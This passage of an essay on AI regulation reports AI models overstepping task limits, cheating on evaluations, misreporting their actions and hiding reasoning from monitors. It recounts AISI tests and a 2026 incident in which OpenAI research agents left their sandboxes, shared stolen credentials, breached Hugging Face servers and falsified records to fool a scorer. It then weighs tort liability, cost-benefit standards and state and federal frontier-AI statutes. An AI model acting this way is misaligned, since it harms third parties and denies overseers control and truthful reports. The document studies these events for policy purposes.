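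Later experiments varied the instructions more. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, AISI put models in simulated hacking exercises to see whether they would attack parties outside the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had fewer runs. Astra often recognized the limits of the task in its reasoning and went past them anyway. The rate fell substantially when the researchers added an instruction that anything not listed was off limits. Vague instructions therefore explain much of the behavior, but people often give them.

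AISI has also studied cheating on ordinary tests, which had no story written to tempt the model. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models 475 times each and that all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers or attacking systems unrelated to the task. Less than half the time, when asked afterwards, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong. AISI does not think they were trying to deceive anyone. The stronger models did not cheat more, and AISI thinks the behavior depends more on how developers trained a model than on how capable it is.

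One of AISI's tests had been set up wrongly and was impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran a program on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. AISI says this set off a security alert and caused no damage. OpenAI's models did something similar in July 2026, on a far larger scale.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent (a running copy of a model that can carry out commands) must exploit a specific flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capability. The agents were supposed to work alone, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access.

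OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an unreleased research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for most of what happened. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The test included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

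Things first went wrong on July 8, when an agent that was stuck on its task left a message where other agents could find it, and they replied. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. They divided up the work, and one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. They also got onto the internet through previously unknown flaws.

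Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. They could have passed by submitting those answers, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how answers were obtained. But some of the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check this. The agents spent days trying to fool the scoring program, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

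The agents inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material about the test. On July 10, one agent found 14 users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Between July 11 and 13, agents used these credentials and further unknown flaws to run commands on 41 of the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 active on the message board in that period.

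Some agents refused, writing that the attack was unethical. Others hesitated and then complied. One paused after noting that it should not harm real systems outside its task, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as authorization and continued.

### Discovery and damage

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, with the help of an AI system that sorts security alerts. It shut the attackers out, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the matter to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, called the attacker an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know whose it was. The company had first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked its requests for containing real attack code. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

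OpenAI did not notice until July 19, after agents had attacked its own research systems and gained administrator access to part of them. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and the two companies established that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI stopped the tests and made its role public on July 21. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff had reported by July 23 that every workload using that family of models had been shut down, but they later found another version and shut it down on July 29.

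Warning signs had been appearing for two months. Agents first exchanged notes in May, during training, and late that month a team inside OpenAI saw some of these exchanges, along with forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responding staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it, closed the flaws it knew of and resumed testing on July 7, the day before the new message board appeared.

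The damage was limited. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, or one every 22 seconds on average. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with the test, and the only customer records they read were technical data about searches. They also downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for several of the company's internal services. They had permission to change code, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face found no unauthorized change that shipped.

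OpenAI says that its customers' data was unaffected, but the incident delayed the company's training work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that one stage of training on its latest models stopped for two weeks, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. The incident counts as a deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues use, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot".

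### What the incident supports

The attack is strong evidence that capable systems can do serious things nobody asked for. No person directed it, and no researcher had written a scenario to provoke it, so the main objection to the blackmail experiments does not apply. Unclear instructions don't fully explain the attack, since METR found that agents recognized it as out of scope and joined anyway. OpenAI traced part of the behavior to training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of a task. These rewards had made such behavior more common, as people worried about misalignment had said they could.

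The incident also gives some support to the idea of instrumental goals. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials, access and information because these might be useful to the group. The incident shows little self-preservation, though. Agents volunteered to risk or end their own runs so that others could learn how the scoring worked. An agent trying to preserve itself would not do that, although one could argue that the group's project had replaced the individual's.

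METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its sample showed an interest in tampering with the records of their actions. About 7% of the records contained false entries, all of them small and easy to spot, though METR could not rule out subtler ones. In the cases it examined, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. Greenblatt adds that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", and that one of the worst examples was a malicious code change with a misleading description. The agents could falsify records and were somewhat inclined to do so, but there was little sign that they were plotting against their overseers.

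AI agents' motives are hard to judge from outside. Hugging Face, working from logs, concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, thought they mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR's evidence was also limited, because its three researchers had only six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to rely on often unreliable AI systems for much of the reading. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise.

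These events do not support two parts of the control argument, because the agents had no lasting goal of their own and the loss of control was reversible. The agents were trying to pass a test, and much of the activity died down when their runs ended. A different model later found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access, but this was more like opportunistic reuse than the continuation of a plan. Hugging Face expelled the agents within days, and OpenAI shut down the models without any report that they resisted.

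### Whether it was mainly a security failure

Another reading is that the incident shows more about careless engineering than about the nature of AI. OpenAI gave expert hacking agents impossible tasks, removed safeguards, let them share credentials for an internal service and continued after several alarms. A human intruder could have used the same flaws. Bruce Schneier, the security writer who had dismissed Anthropic's Mythos announcement as marketing, compared the episode to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988 and whose author was convicted. He asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the same computer-crime law. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

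OpenAI's findings give this view a good deal of support. The company was not running its systems for monitoring models' written reasoning during these tests, and it estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a test built after the incident, agents given the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT product were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. These are a company's estimates about its own products, made with hindsight, but AISI's test supports the view too. In that test, a model with an impossible task also looked for a way into its examiners' systems, and it failed because the institute had built them securely.

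Weak security let the agents succeed, but it doesn't explain why they tried. A careful operator would still have had hundreds of agents looking for a way out. OpenAI addressed both problems by tightening its networks and starting to train models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from other agents. Stix and colleagues would start with what a system is allowed to access, because researchers understand permissions better than they understand a model's tendencies. That approach would have helped here if OpenAI had known what its agents could reach, but they got out through flaws it didn't know about.

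The security reading implies that operators can prevent loss of control by taking known precautions, but one of the richest and most experienced AI companies had not taken them and did not act on the warning signs it had. Anyone who expects competent operators to keep weaker systems contained has to explain why the next company would do better.

Monitoring worked so well in hindsight partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing. METR noticed that they did not try to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not read it. Developers can't count on agents leaving such a clear record. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. When OpenAI told its models to alter their visible reasoning, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%,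 according to Financial Express. Astra also produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may be better behaved, but the warnings come from monitoring, which can find less when a model shows less of its reasoning.

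## Why a danger would justify a law

Neither the weaponization argument nor the control argument leads to regulation by itself. Both conclude that AI could do great harm, but many dangerous things need no new law, because the people in charge of them already take care or because existing law makes them. To get from the danger to a law, proponents need four more premises:

1. Developers will not take enough care unprompted.
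2. Existing law does not make them.
3. A new rule would reduce the risk.
4. The rule would cost less than it saves.

Someone who fears both dangers can still reject one of these premises and oppose regulation.

### An illustration with a firm that cannot pay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company is worth $50 billion and that its work has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. Society's expected loss is the chance multiplied by the harm, or $1 billion a year. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most a thousandth of $50 billion, or $50 million a year.

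Now suppose that a safeguard costing $200 million a year would remove the risk completely. Society would gain a net $800 million a year, but the company would lose at least $150 million a year, so it would not buy the safeguard if it cared only about money. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof" because no court can make it pay for all the harm it does.

The result depends heavily on the size of the company. The table keeps the same risk, harm and safeguard.

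| Company's worth | Most it can expect to lose per year | Does the safeguard pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 million | No |
| $200 billion | $200 million | Breaks even |
| $800 billion | $800 million | Yes |
| $1.75 trillion | $1 billion | Yes |

The last two rows are roughly what Anthropic was worth in May and November 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* gives the higher figure, for the company's first day on the stock market. The simplest version of this argument therefore no longer applies to the leading developers, although it still applies to many smaller ones.

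However, even a very large company may be unable to pay, because market value is not cash and much of it would vanish after a catastrophe. The harm could also be larger. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from the policy analyst Dean Ball in which someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Victims might also lose in court. If they had only a one-in-five chance of winning, the $1.75 trillion company's expected loss from lawsuits would fall to $200 million, and the safeguard would only break even.

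Companies also care about their reputations, and their staff are exposed to the same dangers as everyone else. Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos Preview and when it blocked most biology questions on Fable 5. OpenAI, however, resumed its hacking tests after several alarms. Competition can lead developers to take more care or less. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) describes an economic model in which incentives, market structure and public policy help determine whether developers choose speed or safety. The premise that developers will take too little care is therefore plausible but not certain.

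### Suing after the harm

The existing law that applies most widely is tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever harmed them. Its two main standards are negligence, under which victims have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it was careful. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) argues for strict liability when the most powerful systems cause a catastrophe, as the law already imposes for other ultrahazardous activities. Tsalidis wrote it for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

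Liability has an advantage over regulation because no official has to know in advance which precautions are best. A developer that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to find out for itself. But this works only if the developer can afford to pay. In the 2026 law article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer under strict liability, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

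Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence standard, partly because a careful company can escape liability, which gives it a reason to take extra care. In another of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in harm and can choose among three safety programs. The costs and risks below are his, and the totals follow from them.

| Program | Risk of the harm | Program cost plus society's expected loss | Program cost plus developer's expected loss under strict liability |
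|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer does best with the basic program, even though the comprehensive one is best for society. If courts excused any developer that had bought the advanced program, the developer would spend $50 million on it to avoid a total cost of $60 million. If courts excused only developers with the comprehensive program, buying the basic one and risking bankruptcy would be cheaper. A negligence rule therefore improves the developer's incentives, but in this example it cannot get a purely self-interested developer to choose the best level of safety.

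Liability also works only if somebody survives to sue. An essay in Noema that favors strict liability concedes that nobody could bring a lawsuit over human extinction, and that a severe enough disaster could stop the courts from working. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), a minister similarly distinguished extinction from the shocks that economists usually study, such as recessions and wars, after which people can rebuild.

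Ramakrishnan also worries that lawsuits discourage developers from looking for danger. A company that tests thoroughly can point to its diligence, but it also creates records showing that it knew of a risk, which could expose it to punitive damages. This matters more for AI than for most products because the public relies on developers to discover what their systems can do. After a disaster, a company facing ruin might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

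Several scholars have tried to repair liability instead of replacing it. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier companies jointly responsible for damages that one of them could not pay, which would give each a reason to care about its rivals' safety. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would have courts add punitive damages to smaller harms that are correlated with uninsurable ones. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might be unconstitutional. It proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers in advance according to their risk. But setting the charge would require an estimate of the risk, and the paper concedes that governments could not pay damages for an existential catastrophe either.

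Supporters and skeptics of regulation largely agree on these limits of tort law. An essay in Lawfare gives tort law an important but subsidiary role and says administrative regulation would probably be the better choice if only one were available. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which looks for a private alternative, also finds that tort law is weakest when it governs frontier development.

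### Whether a rule would work, and at what price

Even if developers take too little care, a law might not help. It is fairly clear what a rule on weaponization could require, because some companies already test whether their models give dangerous help, filter answers and check accounts. But the rule would achieve little if attackers could switch to an open-weight model or one from a developer abroad.

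Control poses a more basic difficulty, because nobody knows how to guarantee that a system far more capable than people will accept correction. A law that required such a guarantee would effectively ban these systems until someone found a way to provide it. A more modest law could require precautions that developers already understand, such as monitoring agents' reasoning and stopping a test when an alarm goes off. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that such precautions have some value, but it does not suggest that they could contain a much more capable system.

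Rules can prevent useful work as well as create paperwork. Fable 5's biology filters turned away legitimate scientists, and a law requiring such filters would make that problem harder to reduce. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that well-designed regulation often helps innovation. He cites a pilot of voluntary US guidance on AI risk in which 67% of participants said it had streamlined their processes, and a study that found a 15% rise in funding for financial start-ups in a "regulatory sandbox", where companies try out products under supervision. Neither example is strong evidence about mandatory rules for frontier models, because the guidance was voluntary and a sandbox usually relaxes rules for the companies inside it. Abiri's evidence counts against the claim that all regulation slows innovation, but the burden of a particular AI law depends on its details.

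### Three standards of justification

How much evidence a government needs before it acts depends on the standard it applies. The precautionary principle allows action before the evidence is complete. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty about a threat of serious or irreversible damage is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Both AI dangers could cause irreversible damage, so the principle seems to fit them well.

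Officials can justify a law as a precaution without quantifying the risk. This is useful when nobody can quantify it, but it leaves them without a clear way to tell a credible threat from a frightening but implausible one. Precaution can also be a reason not to delay AI. If advanced AI would speed up vaccine research, delaying it could leave people exposed to a natural pandemic, which is also a threat of serious and irreversible harm.

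Cost-benefit analysis compares what a rule saves with what it costs, so it needs at least a rough probability of the harm. Analysts can work with a less precise estimate if they calculate how likely the harm would have to be for the rule to break even. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of a $1 trillion harm. The rule is worth having if that chance would be above 0.2% a year without it, so officials need to judge only whether the true figure is higher or lower than that. At the 1-in-1,000 chance in the earlier illustration, the rule would cost twice as much as it saved.

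Cost-benefit analysis becomes less helpful when the possible harm is extinction. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million or more. At $10 million per death, reducing the yearly chance of losing all 340 million Americans by one in a million would be worth $3.4 billion, even if we ignored everyone abroad and all future generations. Nobody can measure a probability that small, yet billions of dollars depend on it. Regulators who use cost-benefit analysis would then reach much the same conclusions as they would through precaution.

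The economist Charles Jones used the United States' experience with Covid-19 to estimate how much the country should spend on the existential risks from AI. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he concluded that it should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and more than 20% in some scenarios. The estimate varies widely with the assumptions. It supports spending on safety research more directly than it supports a licensing law, which might cost a great deal and reduce the risk very little.

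Industry parity requires only that governments treat AI like other dangerous industries. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, defended this standard before a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said companies should have to show independent, government-appointed experts that the benefits of their products outweigh the harms. He would start with child safety, which has wide political support, and then add national-security standards that bar companies from selling a system that can teach terrorists to make bioweapons or releasing one that could overthrow the government.

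In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that nuclear plant operators have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the plant is acceptably safe, and that regulators approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments in advance. He suggests similar requirements before large training runs.

Under parity with other industries, an unknown probability of harm matters less than who has to produce the evidence. Tegmark's rule would make the company show that its system is safe, so a system that nobody can assess would stay off the market, whereas it could be sold if the government had to prove danger. Drug companies know how to run a trial, but nobody has an accepted test to show that an AI system could not overthrow a government. Treating AI "like other industries" could therefore be much stricter than it sounds.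 The phrase also doesn't specify which industry to copy, and most software is sold without anyone's approval. Tegmark sometimes uses a more extreme comparison. In a debate that Shapira published, he argued that superintelligence has a far worse downside than hydrogen bombs, which no country lets companies sell.

### The California report on incomplete evidence

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) gives the most careful account of how to act when the evidence is incomplete. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on frontier models. The report does not argue for or against any bill.

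Bommasani and colleagues start from an "evidence dilemma" described in an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. A government that acts early may impose useless rules, while one that waits may act too late. They argue that evidence includes more than harm that has already happened. Nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would cause extensive damage. They would also use simulations, deliberate attempts to make systems fail, and comparisons with past technologies as evidence.

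Two of Bommasani and colleagues' comparisons are about companies that knew more than the public. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and tobacco companies confirmed it in their own research while publicly encouraging doubt. American cigarette packs carried no warning until 1966. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that outsiders need a way to check what companies say about their own products, though they do not accuse AI companies of the same motives.

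Both comparisons are limited because the people raising the alarm turned out to be right, and a fair test would also count false alarms. The nuclear example is weaker still as a guide to AI, because physicists had a reliable theory of what a bomb would do, and researchers have nothing comparable for a superintelligent system.

The examples are enough to support what Bommasani and colleagues recommend, which is mostly gathering evidence. They favor public disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Such rules are useful even if the danger turns out to be small, because they help people find that out. A duty to report incidents, for example, might have alerted outsiders to the warning signs that OpenAI saw before the attack on Hugging Face. Justifying a ban would require more confidence about the size of the risk.

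### Whether existing powers are enough

Some opponents accept the dangers but think governments can manage them without laws aimed at AI. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns*, a 2024 report from the Washington think tank ITIF, recommends AI-specific regulation for only four of the 28 concerns it covers. It recommends regulation that isn't specific to AI for the concern that AI could help people build bioweapons, and nonregulatory policies specific to AI for superintelligence.

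This argument is persuasive where an attacker must obtain physical materials whose supply can be controlled. For example, a rule requiring sellers to screen orders for synthetic DNA works whether the buyer learned from a chatbot or a textbook. The argument is much less persuasive for loss of control of an AI, which need not involve any such purchase. Existing legal powers can also be poorly suited to the danger, as with the June 2026 export order against Anthropic.

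Courts can address only part of the danger. The Morris worm infected 5% to 10% of all computers on the internet within a day, and Bommasani and colleagues note that convicting its creator did not fix the weaknesses the worm had exposed. Ramakrishnan notes that product liability does not cover a model that escapes from a developer's own tests, because the developer has not sold anything. A negligence claim could cover the escape, but only after it had caused damage.

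### Whether rules would come too early

Dean Ball, who gave the $5 trillion example, was the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he doubted that a superintelligence would become an enemy of humanity and feared that early rules could lock in a bad path. A legislature writing detailed safety rules in 2023 would have designed them for chatbots, before companies let thousands of agents work together, and laws are harder to update than software.

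Ball's own record suggests a reply. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, after new "reasoning" models had impressed him. SB 53 relies mainly on transparency. In an essay that Ramakrishnan quotes, he and Ball wrote that a chief task of frontier regulation is to reduce uncertainty about the risks. So the objection is strongest against rules that prescribe a particular safety method and much weaker against rules that help people learn. Waiting can also make problems harder to fix. Early internet engineers designed for a small, trusted community, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that the resulting security flaws became very hard to remove once everyone depended on the network.

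### Whether fear protects the largest companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to its own advantage. A leading AI company could gain from exaggerating danger, because expensive rules would keep out smaller rivals. Futurism pointed out that Dario Amodei published his January 2026 essay on AI's dangers while Anthropic was raising money at a $350 billion valuation, and argued that he had an enormous financial interest in presenting himself as the solution.

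AI companies do have an interest in regulation, but that doesn't show whether the warning is true. People with no AI company to protect have given the same warning. Companies can also gain from weak rules, and Abiri suspects that the campaign against regulation serves firms that want to avoid oversight. Both possible motives are reasons to check companies' claims independently.

The design of a law affects how much it helps incumbents. A $5 million audit would take half of a start-up's $10 million training budget but only 0.5% of a $1 billion one. A compute threshold would exempt the start-up, and Belfield expected frontier rules to reach only five to ten of the largest companies. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, accepts that liability would create new barriers to entry but cites scholars who think the industry will produce natural monopolies anyway. Neither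 point resolves the problem for open weights, because a rule against publishing powerful models could destroy a rival's business model without affecting companies that sell access.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Stout (2026) argues in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* that everyone knows AI is risky, as electricity and aviation are, and that the hard question is "where the risk attaches". A law aimed at AI in general may miss the source of the risk and burden harmless uses. This argument is sound for most applications. A hospital that relies on a faulty diagnostic tool is easier to regulate through hospital rules than through a general AI law, and the same model might be safe for writing letters.

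The advice works less well for the two dangers here. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, and someone planning mass murder will not obey another rule about chatbots. The developer can act before the crime, while the user has good reason to hide. A loss of control may involve no user at all, as in the attack on Hugging Face. By Stout's own test, these risks attach at least partly to the developer. His objection still counts against applying the same rules to small models that have neither ability.

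### Building resilience instead

Another alternative is to let capable AI spread and prepare society to withstand it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides such measures into making harmful use harder, defending against it when it happens, and limiting the damage afterwards. To prepare for an attack on the power grid, for example, a country could get better at detecting intruders, share warnings among utilities and keep spare equipment for repairs.

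Bernardi and colleagues argue that controls on models will become less effective as AI gets cheaper to build. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. If dangerous abilities spread the same way, a government would eventually have to watch thousands of small developers, which they consider both impractical and undesirable. Resilience also avoids much of the burden on legitimate users, since better disease detection does not require turning away vaccine researchers.

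This is a strong argument for spending on defenses, but Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on models. Adaptation takes time, and controls on the newest models can provide some of that time. Adaptation also often needs its own laws. In their example, speed limits helped reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain. Drivers and lawmakers could learn from many separate accidents over decades, but nobody could learn that way from a pandemic that killed most people or from a permanent loss of control.

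## How bills and statutes define the two dangers

California's legislature included both the weaponization and control arguments in the opening findings of SB 53, its law on frontier models. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, legislators were concerned about catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The findings are not binding, however, and a company's duties depend on the definitions later in the statute, where a few words can decide whether an event is covered.

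Three states now have such laws. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York enacted its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to follow California's wording closely. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The three laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words.

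The federal texts vary more. S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), came from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), both date from July 2026. Anthropic published its own framework for a federal law in June 2026 (Quartz, 2026). The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

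### Whom the rules cover and what they require

| Text | Status | Covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 1, 2026 | Models above 10^26 training operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Same, but report within 72 hours; register with the state |
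| SB 315 (Illinois) | In force from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Same as California | Same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Assess risks and keep them acceptable; report serious incidents |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Models above 10^26 operations, with extra tiers for large developers | Framework, yearly audit, 72-hour incident reports; licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
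| S. 2938 | Senate bill | Any developer of a system above 10^26 operations | Take part in federal testing before deployment |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Systems with over $100 million of computing, if they bring in at least $500 million a year | Be able to shut the system down; report incidents within 15 days |
| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | Models above 10^25 operations, if the developer has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research | Independent safety testing |

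The revenue tests suit the weaponization argument better than the control argument. A model that millions of people can use gives attackers more opportunities, and it usually earns money. But a laboratory could spend billions on a superintelligent system and sell nothing until it was finished. With no revenue, the laboratory would not be a "large" developer under the state laws, so it would not need a safety framework. It would still have to report certain incidents, but it would not face the state penalties, which apply only to large developers.

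The FRONTIER Act would also fail to cover a laboratory with no sales, because it requires both high revenue and high spending. It defines a large developer as one that has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Anthropic's framework would cover a high-spending laboratory with no sales because it requires only one of the two. S. 2938 would cover it too, because it has no revenue test.

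As algorithms improve, a regulator might want to cover models that took less computing to train. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. In California, a state department recommends changes each year and may suggest a higher or lower threshold, but only the legislature can make the changes.

The AI Kill Switch Act sets its computing threshold at $100 million, so the number of operations needed to reach it would change with prices. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. At full speed, 10^26 operations would take about 28 million chip-hours and cost $56 million, and $100 million would buy 1.8 × 10^26. If the rental price halved, the threshold would rise to 3.6 × 10^26 operations, even if larger models were no safer. The Department of Homeland Security could correct for this when it updates the definition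 each year.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American and international rules repeatedly include the same measures, such as safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessment. Under the state laws, developers write many of their own rules. A large developer chooses and publishes the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, and must then follow them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with its framework, so a company with a weak framework can still pass.

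Federal verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would also judge whether the largest developers' precautions were adequate. S. 2938 would put the government in charge of testing and fine violators at least $1 million a day. It would ban deployment unless the developer takes part in the tests and hands over what the Energy Department requests, which may include the model's weights, but it wouldn't require the developer to pass. PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed the bill in committee in June 2026.

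### What counts as help with a weapon

The texts differ more in how they describe the dangers.

| Text | Weapons clause | Control clause | Harm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Evading the control of the developer or user; also an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
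| EU Code of Practice | Making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks easier or more damaging; large-scale cyberattacks | People losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model | No fixed number |
| FRONTIER Act | Help "not publicly available" with the same four kinds of weapon or a cyber weapon | Nearly the same as the state laws | Same as the state laws, but none for reporting a loss of control |
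| S. 2938 | A risk of weaponization by a foreign adversary, foreign terrorist organization or other adversary of the US government | Any of seven behaviors, such as pursuing unintended goals; also "scheming" | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Pursuing an unintended goal, resisting shutdown or hiding from a monitor, outside structured testing | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage for other unintended conduct; none for these behaviors |
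| Anthropic's framework | Biological weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Loss of control; AI that speeds up AI development | "Catastrophic" risk |

The FRONTIER Act makes marginal risk part of the definition of the danger, because whether help is "not publicly available" depends on what the attacker could have found elsewhere. "Expert-level" instead describes the quality of the help. Suppose a novice sends a chatbot a photograph of a failed cell culture and the chatbot spots an elementary mistake. Any biology student could have spotted it, so the help is hardly expert-level. But no textbook contains a diagnosis of that particular culture, so the help might well count under the FRONTIER Act.

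The state laws also account for marginal risk, but through an exception for information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". The FRONTIER Act keeps this exception but also changes the main clause. The side that relies on an exception usually has to prove that it applies, so a developer would probably have to show under the state laws that the information was public, while the government would probably have to show under the FRONTIER Act that the help was not public.

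Either way, a court would have to decide how much similarity is enough. Under any of these four texts, AI companies could repeat the defense they made in April 2026, that their chatbots' answers reflected public information. That defense would be strong if a model had repeated one published protocol, but much weaker if it had combined forty papers into a plan and corrected the user's mistakes.

The exception applies only when the public source is something "other than a foundation model", the legal term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous information by saying that a rival's chatbot already provides it. The FRONTIER Act's main clause doesn't repeat this limit, so a developer might still argue that help is "publicly available" if a free Chinese model provides it.

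#### Cyberattacks directed by people

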